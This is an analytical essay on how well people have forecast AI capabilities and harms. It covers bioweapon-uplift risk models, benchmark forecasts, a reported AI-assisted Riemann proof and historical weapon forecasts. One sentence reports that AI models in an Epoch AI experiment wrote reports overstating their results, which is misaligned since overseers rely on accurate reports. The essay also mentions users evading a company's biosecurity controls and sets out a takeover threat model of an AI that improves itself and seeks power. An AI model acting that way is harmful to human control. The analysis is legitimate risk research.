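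By September 2026 Anthropic was more confident about its models' abilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR objected that this second judgment may depend on fewer than ten experts. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the next model, Mythos 5.2, gave expert teams more help, but none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

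Anthropic has also looked for misuse by ordinary customers. That September it described five cases in which users had evaded its controls and done research that could support biological weapons. It also counted about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days (McPhillips reported both findings for CNN). Much legitimate research on infectious disease looks the same from outside, so these findings are weak evidence about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

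### From a trial result to expected deaths

A future trial could still find a large uplift. Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) who later helped run the Active Site trial, tried to estimate how many deaths that would cause. The estimate covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. It leaves out governments, larger groups like Aum, and weapons such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person.

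For each group of people $i$, the model multiplies the number of people in it ($A_i$), the share who could make a virus in a laboratory ($L_i$), the share of those who would not be stopped ($O_i$), and the share who would try in a given year ($R_i$). It adds up the groups and multiplies by the probability that an attack grows into an epidemic ($E$):

$$P(\text{epidemic in a year}) \approx E \times \sum_i A_i \times L_i \times O_i \times R_i$$

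In the AI scenario, the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points, and AI also helps attackers plan. The table gives Righetti's main inputs, with a rough calculation of how much each group adds to the yearly risk.

| Group | Number of people | Able to make a virus, before and with AI | Would try each year, per million able | Yearly risk, before and with AI |
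|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.04% → 0.87% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.26% |
| All groups | | | | 0.17% → 1.4% |

The calculation sets $E$ at 20 percent and assumes that 67 percent of biologists and 33 percent of everyone else would escape detection. Righetti's table labels the last two figures as the shares who would be stopped, but the published results fit better if they are the shares who get through. The table's labels would also mean, oddly, that trained biologists are caught twice as often as amateurs.

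Righetti's own results are 0.15 percent a year before AI and about 1.0 percent with it. They differ slightly from the table because they come from simulations that vary every input over a range.

Science graduates account for about 70 percent of the increase. They contribute little at first because only a small share could do the work, but there are 20 million of them, so raising that share by ten percentage points adds two million capable people. The scenario also assumes that twice as many capable graduates would try. If attempts did not double in the two less expert groups, the total in the table would rise only to about 0.8 percent.

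The rate of attempts is the hardest input to check, because there are hardly any past cases from which to estimate it. Righetti's inputs imply that, before AI, someone able to make a virus and avoid detection would try about once in 115 years, and that with AI this would rise to about once in 15 years. If the true rate is a tenth of Righetti's, the risk is also a tenth as large.

Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Expected deaths then rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The extra 12,000 deaths are equivalent to about \$100 billion of harm, or roughly \$8 million per death. These figures appear to be the midpoints of the simulations. Multiplying a 1.0 percent risk by 2.5 million deaths gives 25,000 a year. The average across the simulations would also be higher than the midpoint, because the worst outcomes are so bad.

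Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk with AI is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 percent to about 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower midpoints, of 0.1 percent before AI and 0.6 percent with it. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the structure and numbers of Righetti's model may have influenced their estimates.

The Active Site trial directly tests one input. The share of people who completed the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and a rough 95 percent interval for the change runs from −10 to +7. A ten-point rise therefore looks unlikely for mid-2025 models, at least over eight weeks, but better models or more time could still produce one.

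### What experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

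Most experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test until after 2030. Tests by the institute and SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than those experts expected. People have also underestimated AI's progress in other fields.

When Parry and colleagues surveyed their own forecasters several months later, the median estimate for a similar disaster was still 0.3 percent, well below the 1.5 percent implied by the first survey. The forecasters lowered it to 0.2 percent after learning the results of the laboratory trial. The two surveys had different participants and defined the disaster slightly differently, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the first group, who had underestimated the model's capability, probably assumed too readily that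 its performance on the exam would translate into harm.

The experts also thought safeguards would work well. They put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also kept their models closed and hard to trick and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Checks on DNA orders work whichever AI model an attacker uses.

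### Practical skill and the quiet record

Sceptics think information was never the main barrier to biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that weapons programmes depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn from experience and from each other and can hardly write down. She used this argument to explain why well-funded programmes, including Aum's, achieved so little. If she is right, improving written advice should not help a novice much, and the Active Site trial seems to support her.

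Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term groups together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Beginners can learn to handle equipment and follow a procedure within weeks or months, whereas learning to diagnose unfamiliar experimental failures can take years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills.

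In the trial, more than half the participants without AI managed to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Yet about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even though they were given the materials. Jia and colleagues are probably right that the need for manual skill is a weak defence on its own, but the difficulty of carrying out several steps correctly in a row was still a strong defence in 2025.

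The sceptics can also point to 25 years without a biological attack that killed thousands. As with nuclear war, a long period without one is good evidence against a high yearly risk but barely helps distinguish between low ones. The chance of 25 years without such an attack would have been 96 percent at Righetti's pre-AI estimate of 0.15 percent a year, and still 78 percent at 1 percent a year.

The next few years will not settle the matter either. If AI has already raised the risk to 1 percent a year, there is still a 95 percent chance that nothing will happen in the next five years. Forecasters would learn more from a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7 percent of AI users to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. If 25 percent of AI users completed them, compared with 5 percent of people without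 AI, the forecasters would raise their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

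## Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Like the biosecurity experts who thought AI was years away from matching virologists on a test, many forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, disease, nuclear weapons and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to results that AI later achieved.

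| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. If the four outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' estimates. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so the forecasters' errors were closer to a single large mistake.

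They overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$3.50 to \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost \$7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of the risk of human extinction, so the results do not show whose long-term fears are right.

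### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already found similar errors in a contest that began in August 2021. Professional forecasters predicted the best scores that any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) by 30 June 2022. On MATH, where the best score at the time was 6.9 percent, they predicted 12.7 percent. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU they predicted 57.1 percent, and the actual score was about 68. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions.

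The MATH result appeared on the day of the deadline, so the forecast would have looked much better if Google had published a day later. A day's delay would have made little difference to the longer-range forecasts. The same forecasters had expected a score just above 50 percent in 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high at the time. Steinhardt also paid about \$2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose members gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50.3 percent even in 2026.

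Progress was slower than forecast on one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether systems could recognise images altered to fool them. AI companies had less commercial reason to work on this than on mathematics or general knowledge.

Forecasters did better in the second year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) ranks the crowd forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, roughly level with Steinhardt's own, followed by those of the 2022 tournament's AI experts and then its superforecasters. The superforecasters had at first given only a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would exceed 55 percent in 2024. Many apparently did not know it had just jumped to 50 percent.

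Steinhardt had earlier judged from hallway conversations that AI researchers were worse than professional forecasters at predicting what AI would be able to do. The researchers did better when they had to write down numbers and could win a little money.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers cover much longer periods, so most of their forecasts can't be scored yet. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives 2061 as the median answer in an earlier round. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and got a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median from the 2022 round.

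The median can move by thirteen years between one survey and the next, so it is not a very reliable guide. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, the median date by which machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

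In the first round, in 2016, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026 and to drive trucks as well as people by 2027. ChatGPT could write such essays by the end of 2022. A few driverless trucks carry freight in Texas, but the trucking forecast would need a great deal of progress in 2027 to come true in general.

### Forecasts made for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI a year later. Most were fairly junior people who worked in or followed AI, and half expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

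| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
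| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmarks much better than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 had. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and many of them answered after OpenAI's o3 model had already raised some of the scores. They were also far more optimistic about AI than most people. Their largest benchmark error was on hacking, a few months before Anthropic finished Mythos.

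They also gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Epoch AI counts this forecast as an underestimate of how much AI could help a novice. However, OpenAI first adopted the rating as a precaution, so the outcome is better evidence of the company's caution than of how much its models help novices.

### Forecasts made for 2026

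In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems able to produce novel insights, and it did. Anthropic's forecast is not due for a few months, and so far it looks much more accurate for mathematics than for most other disciplines.

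The sharpest disagreement in 2025 was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers \$1 million each. Mathematicians had solved one since the institute announced the prizes in 2000. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and its partners were close to solving another, within a year or a year and a half. In June the Clay Institute's president said people were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

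In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. On Metaculus, the 230 people answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38 percent in November 2025.

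In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hassabis had predicted roughly when this would happen, but he expected a different company to do it.

LEAP's rules count a solution only once the Clay Institute recognises it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the institute waits at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030, about twice the experts' median. The 2027 forecast will count as accurate even if AI has found a solution by then, so anyone who later reads the 2027 scores without knowing the rules could conclude that the sceptics were right about AI.

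### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous of the Millennium problems. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve it when asked, but had found a new result on a related question. Howlett wrote in *Scientific American* that the hypothesis remained open (*No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, in a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

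Hardly anyone had forecast a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Metaculus's estimated date for a proof was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat sooner. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within forty days, it answered 0.05 percent.

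Eliezer Yudkowsky says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This makes it harder to dismiss the proof on the grounds that AI was bound to solve some famous problem and people would have called any of them a great surprise. But Alpöge had guided Claude to the right approach before it outpaced him, so the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

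After the announcement, some forecasters seem to have overcorrected. Within a week, a prediction market's implied chance of someone resolving another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 had risen from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

Broader measures also rose faster than expected. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous record. A gain of that size would have taken more than four months at the earlier rate.

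That month, a week before the Riemann proof, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now wrote that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for his forecast. The researcher Ege Erdil was less convinced, and in a debate on Patel's podcast at the end of November he gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

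### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters have also expected too much of machines too soon, sometimes by decades. Starting from the rate at which coal production doubled, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that by 2025 or sooner technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats Adams as a forerunner of people who now expect AI to transform everything.

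The founders of AI research made confident forecasts too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". Simon and Newell had programs that proved simple theorems, and they assumed the same methods would solve harder problems.

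Later overestimates were mostly about jobs and products.

| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | True of some tasks, but demand for radiologists grew |
| Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | About 0.27% of all US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 |
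| Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Elon Musk, 2019 | None in 2020 |
| AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, 2024 | Wrong |
| AI will write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Dario Amodei, March 2025 | Wrong for the software industry as a whole |

Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". In 2017 researchers at Stanford University reported that their system detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the radiologists they tested. Yet Deena Mousa's *The algorithm will see you now* (2025) found that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. Hinton later said that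 he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. His forecast of what AI would be able to do was partly right, but following the advice he based on it would have left hospitals short of radiologists.

Amodei's forecast was more accurate inside AI companies than outside them. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but most programmers in 2025 worked elsewhere. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, also overestimated early progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, checked its quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The scenario's most important date, March 2027, when it predicts that an AI will outperform the best human programmers, has not yet arrived.

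Mayland's forecast about driverless cars allows for obstacles that Zimmer and Musk neglected. Companies have to build the cars and win approval city by city, so Mayland assumed that the share of trips would double each year:

$$0.27\% \times 2^3 \approx 2.2\% \text{ in 2027} \qquad 0.27\% \times 2^6 \approx 17.3\% \text{ in 2030}$$

The median LEAP expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. Readers can check in about a year which forecast was closer.

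### Do forecasts of ability and effect err in opposite directions?

These examples suggest that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon it will change the world. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested a similar claim on forecasts that the foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, but that error could have been chance.

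Some of these questions are poor measures of AI's effects. Several were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for other work, and most forecasts came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release. The later survey of 421 people also contradicts the simple pattern, because its forecasters got most benchmarks about right but underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. The forecasters did overestimate public concern about AI, by a factor of about three.

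Revenue is only one kind of economic effect. A company can pay for an AI system long before the system helps it get more work done, or while it is still finding out whether the system helps. The clearest overestimates have been of effects that depended on replacing a whole job, building machinery or getting permission from regulators, none of which is needed to sell a subscription.

### Tests and work

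In one of the few randomised trials of AI in ordinary work, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted a cut of nearly 40 percent. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20 percent (METR, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

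The trial was small, and a slowdown of only 2 percent would also fit the data. Participants used early-2025 models and had an average of five years' experience with the projects they worked on, so they had less to gain from AI than newcomers. But the trial shows that people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work even after weeks of using it.

METR then repeated the trial with newer tools and more programmers. In February 2026 it reported that returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI than without it, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but neither result ruled out a small slowdown. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but it could not tell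 from its data by how much.

Passing a test is also easier than producing work that people will accept. METR asked the maintainers of several software projects to review AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automatic checks, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would.

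The ability to do AI research matters most for forecasts of how fast AI will progress. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human method they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

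These are small studies by one organisation, and a model that scores 82 percent of the required standard may still save its user a lot of time. But someone forecasting from benchmark scores alone would have expected much better results than these studies found.

### Why forecasters underestimated the benchmarks

Many forecasters extend recent scores in a straight line, but scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A common model is

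$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of questions a system answers correctly after $t$ years, $a$ sets the score today and $b$ sets the speed of improvement. Suppose that $a$ is −2.59 and $b$ is 1.3. The score was 2 percent last year and is 7 percent now. Someone who adds five points a year will predict 12, 17 and 22 percent for the next three years, and the curve gives 22, 50 and 79. The underlying ability, $a+bt$, improves at the same steady rate throughout. Such errors matter because, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, safety measures fall behind when capabilities emerge faster than experts expect.

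Investment has grown as well. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold a year, a leading model trained three years from now would use 64 times as much as one trained today, so a forecaster who assumes today's budgets will underestimate the computing power behind future models. Steinhardt made a milder version of this error when he forecast the 2023 MATH score. He allowed for larger models but forgot that companies would also train them on more data.

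Other forecasters based their predictions on what current systems got wrong. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any AI. In LEAP's survey, experts who gave low probabilities for the Millennium problems often argued that existing models could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics. They also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate was a sensible starting point for forecasting what mathematicians would do, but it was little help in predicting what would happen once thousands of AI agents could work on a problem at once.

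Extrapolating a curve is risky too, as Adams showed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Nobody can know in advance that a successor will arrive in time. On SWE-bench, forecasters expected the score to climb quickly to the benchmark's practical limit of around 90 percent, but it stopped at about 81 percent.

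Sceptics object that benchmark scores exaggerate progress. Researchers choose problems with answers that a computer can check, and companies then train their models on similar problems because good scores help sell the models. If so, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on the tests companies were training for, but may have been more accurate about AI in general. The slow progress on altered images and the gap between Epoch AI's index and its staff tasks both support the sceptics' view.

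The objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had a proof to train a model on. Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may still not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. Epoch AI's October experiment is some evidence against that, since a training method is easy to test and the models barely improved on what they were given. But by November, newer models had overtaken both of the models tested.

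## What the errors have in common and how threat models can use them

The table sorts the main forecasts by the point on the way from capability to harm at which they went wrong.

| Forecast | What forecasters misjudged | Direction | Rough size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the first atomic explosion, 1945 | The weapon's power | Too low | 5 times |
| Best AI score on the MATH benchmark in 2022 | Capability | Too low | 4 times |
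| RAF crews finding German oil plants, 1941 | Capability | Too high | At least 5 times in the Ruhr |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1914 | Willingness to use the weapon | Too low | "Never" became most of 13 million tons sunk |
| Gas raids on European cities | Willingness to use the weapon | Too high | No mass raid came |
| Nuclear states in the 1970s | Willingness to build the weapon | Too high | 2 to 4 times |
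| Small drones | Number of uses | Too low | Few gave figures, and armies now use millions a year |
| Air raid casualties in Britain, 1937 | Mostly casualties per ton | Too high | 34 times |
| Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine, 2022 | Damage per attack, and defence | Too high | Physical weapons did at least hundreds of times more damage |
| Novices completing laboratory tasks with AI, 2025 | Turning advice into practical success | Too high | 5 times |
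| AI fakes in the elections of 2024 | Voters reached and persuaded | Too high | No measurable effect on a result |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare, 1916 | Britain's ability to adapt | Too high | Peace within five months never came |

In these cases, which are not a fair sample, forecasters mostly underestimated what a technology could do and overestimated the harm that would follow. The main exceptions are the RAF, which overestimated its own crews, and Oppenheimer, whose reported estimate of deaths at Hiroshima was several times too low. Forecasters erred in both directions about whether anyone would use a weapon.

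The same pattern can appear in one person's forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described what he expected the world to look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), call his technical predictions "eerily accurate". But he has conceded that his predictions about society were, overall, wrong even about the direction of change.

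### Why forecasts of harm were too high

Forecasters often started from the worst incidents they knew. The Air Staff based their casualty rate on raids on London. The Home Office then adopted a higher rate from a few days of bombing in Barcelona, which was about four times the city's rate over almost the whole civil war. An incident becomes famous partly because the weapon is dangerous and partly because the victims were unlucky, so anyone who bases a forecast on it assumes that the bad luck will continue. A modeller who treated NotPetya as a typical cyberattack would make the same mistake.

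Many forecasters also assumed that a rate would stay constant when they multiplied the scale by hundreds or thousands. Bombing forecasts were too high as a result, because later bombs fall on ruins and on streets that people have left, where they do less harm. With AI benchmarks, the same assumption made forecasts too low, because people who added a few points each year missed the period when scores rose quickly. A modeller therefore has to ask whether a rate will rise or fall.

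Most forecasters allowed for countermeasures to some degree. The Air Staff deducted more than half of Germany's bombs from its estimate to account for British defences and other losses, and the drone sceptics trusted air defences too much. Forecasters were worse at foreseeing simple changes in behaviour, such as grouping ships into convoys, leaving a city or holding a wet pad over the mouth.

Intelligence analysts assumed that countries able to build a nuclear bomb would build one. The admirals of 1914 made the opposite mistake when they assumed that Germany would respect the customs of civilised navies. Both groups needed to consider what a government stood to gain and what it had to fear.

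Some forecasters also stood to gain if people believed them. The Air Staff's service depended on the importance of bombing, Panetta wanted Congress to pass a bill, and security companies sell protection against the attacks they predict. Forecasters with something to gain are often right, though. Anthropic had commercial reasons to describe Mythos as powerful, but Epoch AI found that the claims were not just hype. When a forecaster stands to gain, that is a reason to have someone else check the forecast. Nobody in Britain checked the Air Staff's forecast, because the Ministry of Health's hospital division felt unable to argue with the Air Ministry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the institutions making AI forecasts be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

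### Why some forecasts were too low

People who called something impossible were often right about the method they had in mind. Rutherford was right about firing particles at atoms, and Einstein's letter was right about a bomb made of natural uranium. Experts who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2027 had a fair point about 2025 models. In each case someone found another method, or a better version of the old one. A claim of impossibility is much stronger when it rests on a law of nature that applies to every method.

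Experts also neglected mass production when they judged small drones one at a time. The same mistake is easy to make with AI models, which cost almost nothing to copy, though the number of copies that can run at once depends on computing power. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred may still be dangerous if its user has the computing power for ten thousand attempts.

### Armstrong's friction argument

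In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used the failure of Baldwin's forecast to criticise forecasts about AI. Most military professionals had agreed with Baldwin, and reasonable extrapolation from the First World War supported his forecast. Then fighters improved, radar appeared, and cities withstood bombing better than people had expected. Armstrong thought that hardly anyone could have predicted these particular changes, but that people should have expected something to weaken the bomber. He called this "generalised friction", meaning that simple, dramatic forecasts usually run into unforeseen delays and obstacles.

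Armstrong was addressing a model of AI associated with the researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this model, an AI improves its own design, uses its new abilities to improve further, and soon becomes overwhelmingly powerful. It seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. Armstrong compared the model to the supply and demand curves of economics, which are roughly right but too simple to match reality exactly.

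Some friction comes from the many clever people who work on defeating a new weapon. Changing a strategic situation is easier than preserving it, so a weapon that depends on the present situation will probably lose some of its force. Armstrong thought opposition mattered less for AI and put more weight on the details that forecasters leave out. These can speed a process up, but they more often slow or stop it, especially if each stage depends on the one before. Science fiction writers in 1960 extrapolated from the first spaceflights to colonies on Mars without allowing for setbacks or for governments cutting off funding.

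The nuclear chain reaction seems to contradict Armstrong, since it was self-sustaining and worked even though experts had doubted it. He replied that physicists by then had a well-tested theory, which also gave them good reason to expect no surprises. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

He concluded that people should be less certain that AI will rapidly improve itself and should expect the process to take longer, but he still thought a fast and deadly version likely enough to justify great efforts to prevent it. His argument mainly affected the choice of precautions. Some would be useless against an AI that became all-powerful within hours but might help if the process took years. They include building AIs that only answer questions and preparing people to respond later, when they will understand the problem better. If a slow process is more likely than it first seemed, such precautions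 deserve more effort.

### Hindsight, missiles and the Moon

Readers objected that Armstrong was relying on hindsight. Someone in 1932 could equally have argued that governments would spend their money on better bombers. Armstrong's rule would also have implied that somebody would find a reliable defence against intercontinental missiles soon after they existed, but nobody has found one that could stop a large nuclear attack.

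As Armstrong pointed out, missiles partly vindicate Baldwin. His forecast becomes accurate if "bomber" is replaced by "missile", and the threat of retaliation is still the main protection. The Berggruen Institute's *To Understand the Future of Cyber Power* argues that the bombing of Dresden, Tokyo and Hiroshima already matched some of the worst nightmares of early writers on air power. Friction may therefore delay a disaster, or change the weapon that causes it, without making it much less likely. This matters for AI because a catastrophe would still be a catastrophe if it came twenty years late. But timing mattered to British officials, who had to decide how many hospital beds to empty in 1939. A forecast that came true decades later, with a different weapon, did not help them make that decision.

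The bomber also fits the argument less well than Armstrong supposed. Radar and fighters explain little of the error in the British forecast. The Home Office could have used the later Barcelona figures to correct its casualty rate, without relying on any general principle about friction.

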